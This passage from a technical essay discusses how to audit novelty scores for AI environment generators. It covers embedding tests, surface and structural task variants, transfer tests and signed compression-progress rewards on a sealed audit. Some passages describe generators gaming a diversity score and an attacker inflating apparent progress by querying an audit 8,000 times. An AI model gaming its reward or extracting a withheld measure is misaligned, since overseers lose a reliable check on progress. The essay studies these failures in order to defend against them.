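SPADE also partly tests whether a text embedding reflects a change in tasks. The classifier could barely tell early environments from late ones by their embeddings, scoring 0.551 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average distance between environments didn't change. Yet over the same run, the formulas became rarer and the number of reward levels grew.

This is good evidence that the embedding barely registered those changes, but the test did not isolate them. To isolate them, the researchers would have to remove the formula from a set of environments, change nothing else, and measure how far each embedding moved. A different network might also have registered the changes better.

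Embedding code instead of text may help. Li and colleagues argue that embeddings of short solver programs reflect differences in procedure rather than wording. They don't test this directly on pairs of programs with known differences in behaviour, but their benchmark results suggest that the embeddings are useful for training. An environment's code is also much longer than a solver function. In the cube-pushing example, the fault is that the program measures the wrong object's position, a difference of a few words in more than a hundred lines.

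The table applies this to the examples above. Only the entry about formulas draws on a test, and the others are inferences.

| Change | Would a text embedding miss it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A story about an investigation has a two-step solution | Probably, because the story looks the same | Trying short action sequences |
| The success test measures the wrong object | Probably, because very little text changes | Running a policy that ignores the cube |
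| Physics environments stop printing the formula | Largely, in SPADE | Counting printed formulas |
| Self-made labels become less accurate | Yes, if it covers only the question | Checking a sample against independent answers |
| An old task returns after leaving the archive | No, but there is no stored copy to compare it with | Keeping a fixed reference set |

### An audit in two halves

A useful audit should check that the score doesn't rise when only the surface of a task changes, and that it does rise when the task changes but the wording stays the same. The second check is needed because a score that never changes would pass the first.

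An auditor could start with 50 tasks from the archive and write two variants of each. The surface variant has a new setting, names and colours but keeps the rules, as when the warehouse becomes a spaceship. The structural variant keeps as much of the text as possible but changes one rule, for example by adding a hidden lever, removing a formula the learner needs, or ending the attempt at the first collision.

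The auditor then has to confirm that the variants work as intended. A policy that solves the original should succeed just as often in the surface variant, once its observations and actions have been translated, but do clearly worse in the structural variant. With 20 attempts per variant, this takes 2,000 runs.

Next, the auditor scores all 100 variants, along with some exact copies as a baseline, against an archive that contains the originals. The surface variants should score about the same as the exact copies. For a distance-based score, the auditor can also calculate the percentage of tasks whose structural variant scores higher than their surface variant. A result near 50% means the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of variant, and a result below 50% means it tends to be higher for disguised originals than for new tasks.

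To test an interestingness judge, the auditor counts how many surface variants the judge approves and how many structural variants it rejects. Even if the judge approves none of the 50 surface variants, its true approval rate for them could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Scoring needs only 100 embeddings or 100 queries to a judge, so writing and checking the variants would probably take most of the effort.

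This audit covers only the kinds of variation its author thinks of. A generator may vary tasks in other ways, so auditors also need to examine the tasks it produces.

### Transfer tests and withheld measures

Transfer tests can do this for a small sample of tasks. The most useful pairs to test are those where the score doesn't match the learners' behaviour. For example, an auditor might choose ten pairs that are far apart according to the score but in which the learner acts in much the same way, and ten that are nearly identical according to the score but in which the learner's success rates differ greatly.

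Testing 20 pairs in both directions requires up to 40 newly trained learners. At OMNI-EPIC's 2 million steps per task, that is up to 80 million steps, nearly twice the training for the 22 tasks in the run described in detail, counting one attempt per task. Reusing the policies already in the archive would save computation but make the result harder to interpret, because many of them began as policies for similar tasks. If the policy for task B started as the policy for task A, its success in A doesn't show that training in B teaches the same skill.

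A less expensive safeguard is to keep at least one measure out of the generator's reward, prompts and task selection. This could be a benchmark, a ranking of agents, or a count of some property of the code. The generator can't adapt to a measure that doesn't affect it, so a growing gap between that measure and the official score is a warning sign that the generator may be gaming the score.

Researchers can accidentally weaken a withheld measure. Liu and colleagues chose each SPADE version's best checkpoint using the same benchmark average that they report. Choosing the highest of several noisy results inflates each average somewhat. The comparison between versions is less affected, since each version had the same advantage.

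### Signed progress on a sealed audit

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) analyse when a withheld measure can safely serve as a reward. They start from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward an agent for *compression progress*, which is improvement in how well its model predicts, and so compresses, its experience. They measure this progress on a fixed set of test data that the agent never trains on.

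If E(θ) is the average prediction error of a model with weights θ on this sealed audit, the reward at step t is

r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

The reward is *signed*, so it is negative when the agent's predictions get worse. The intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total equals the first error minus the last. If the error falls from 2.0 to 1.5, rises to 1.8 and then falls to 1.4, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6. If the system ignored negative rewards, the total would be 0.9, and an agent could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

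A real audit uses a limited number of test items, so its measured error differs somewhat from the true error. Mittal and Gupta proved that total reward can exceed true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest such difference for any model that training could reach. This limit doesn't grow with the number of training steps. For N possible models, n test items and errors between 0 and R, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

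Δ ≤ R √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 possible models, 512 items, R = 4.6 and 95% confidence, 2Δ is at most about 0.94. This is large compared with the models' final errors in the main experiment, which were around 1.75. Reducing it tenfold would take a hundred times as many items.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The audit stays fixed, and the agent can't choose, change or inspect its contents.
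- The reward counts losses as well as gains.
- The models that training can reach aren't flexible enough to memorise the audit.

Large neural networks can easily violate the last one, which makes Δ too big to be useful.

Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when these assumptions fail, using puzzles in which a model must transform a grid of coloured cells. Progress measured on the agent's training data was about 40 times as large as progress on the sealed audit. This matters for environment generators because a learner's rising success rate in generated environments is the same kind of measure. When they trained a model directly on a small audit, it appeared to improve by 2.39 while its true performance got worse by 1.50.

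Repeated scores can also leak information about the audit. In another test, an attacker saw only the overall score but could request it 8,000 times for an audit of 200 items. The apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64. Rounding the scores, drawing a fresh sample of items for each score, or making the audit much larger kept the excess below the allowance.

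SPADE replaced its environments about 100 times in a run. Releasing one score per replacement in a system like this would mean only about 100 requests, and with 500 audit items the learner would answer 50,000 questions. Scoring the effect of each of the 3,310 environments separately would take over 1.6 million answers, and the effect of a single environment might be too small to detect.

The signed audit reward brought modest practical gains in Mittal and Gupta's experiment. Their system chose among 24 learnable families of puzzles and 8 that were pure noise. Half of its training went to noise when it was rewarded for prediction error alone, compared with 22% under the signed audit reward and 25% when it chose at random. Accuracy was 38.7% with the audit reward and 37.6% with random choice. The system selected from a fixed list, so the experiment did not test a generator that writes new tasks.

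A sealed audit also measures learning rather than novelty. It can show that varied-looking environments are teaching the learner nothing useful for the audit, but skills it doesn't test don't raise the score. If the audit were the only reward, it would push a generator towards whatever the audit's designers had thought to test. It therefore works better as a check on a diversity score than as a replacement for one.

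### World models without source code

Some generators produce no code to inspect. Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates the next video frames in response to a user's or agent's actions. *Imagined Autocurricula*, by Güzel and colleagues (2025), uses a world model to train a learner and, according to Liu and colleagues, applies the level-replay method PLR to experience the model generates.

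With such a generator, an auditor can't count reward levels, compare solver programs or check which object a success test measures. The network may be given a text prompt, but it isn't guaranteed to follow it. The rules can also change during an attempt. A box that was too heavy to move might slide easily after the robot looks away and back, even though the prompt and image style stay the same. An image embedding would probably not capture this change, because each frame could look normal.

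Auditors would have to infer the rules by acting, for example by having a robot push the same kind of box many times and recording how often it moves. They would need about 75 pushes in each of the two worlds to reliably detect a fall in that rate from 95% to 80%, and would have to repeat the test for every rule they wanted to check.

Both halves of the audit become harder. Changing the setting in a prompt from a warehouse to a spaceship is easy, but the network may change the physics along with the scenery, so the auditor can't assume that only the surface changed. A structural change, such as adding a lever that controls the plate, may not take effect.

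Success is also harder to determine because there are no stored positions to check. A vision model could judge it from the video. Faldor and colleagues tried this in simulation for OMNI-EPIC, giving vision-language models one snapshot of the robot per second of each attempt. They found the models of the time too inaccurate and used code instead. Newer models may do better, but auditors would still have to measure their error rates in the worlds being judged.

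Rankings of agents, transfer tests and sealed audits would still work, because they measure performance and need no source code. The audits should run in the real world or in a simulator with known rules. If they ran inside the same world model, a learner could score well by exploiting mistakes in the generated physics, and its score would be mistaken for progress.
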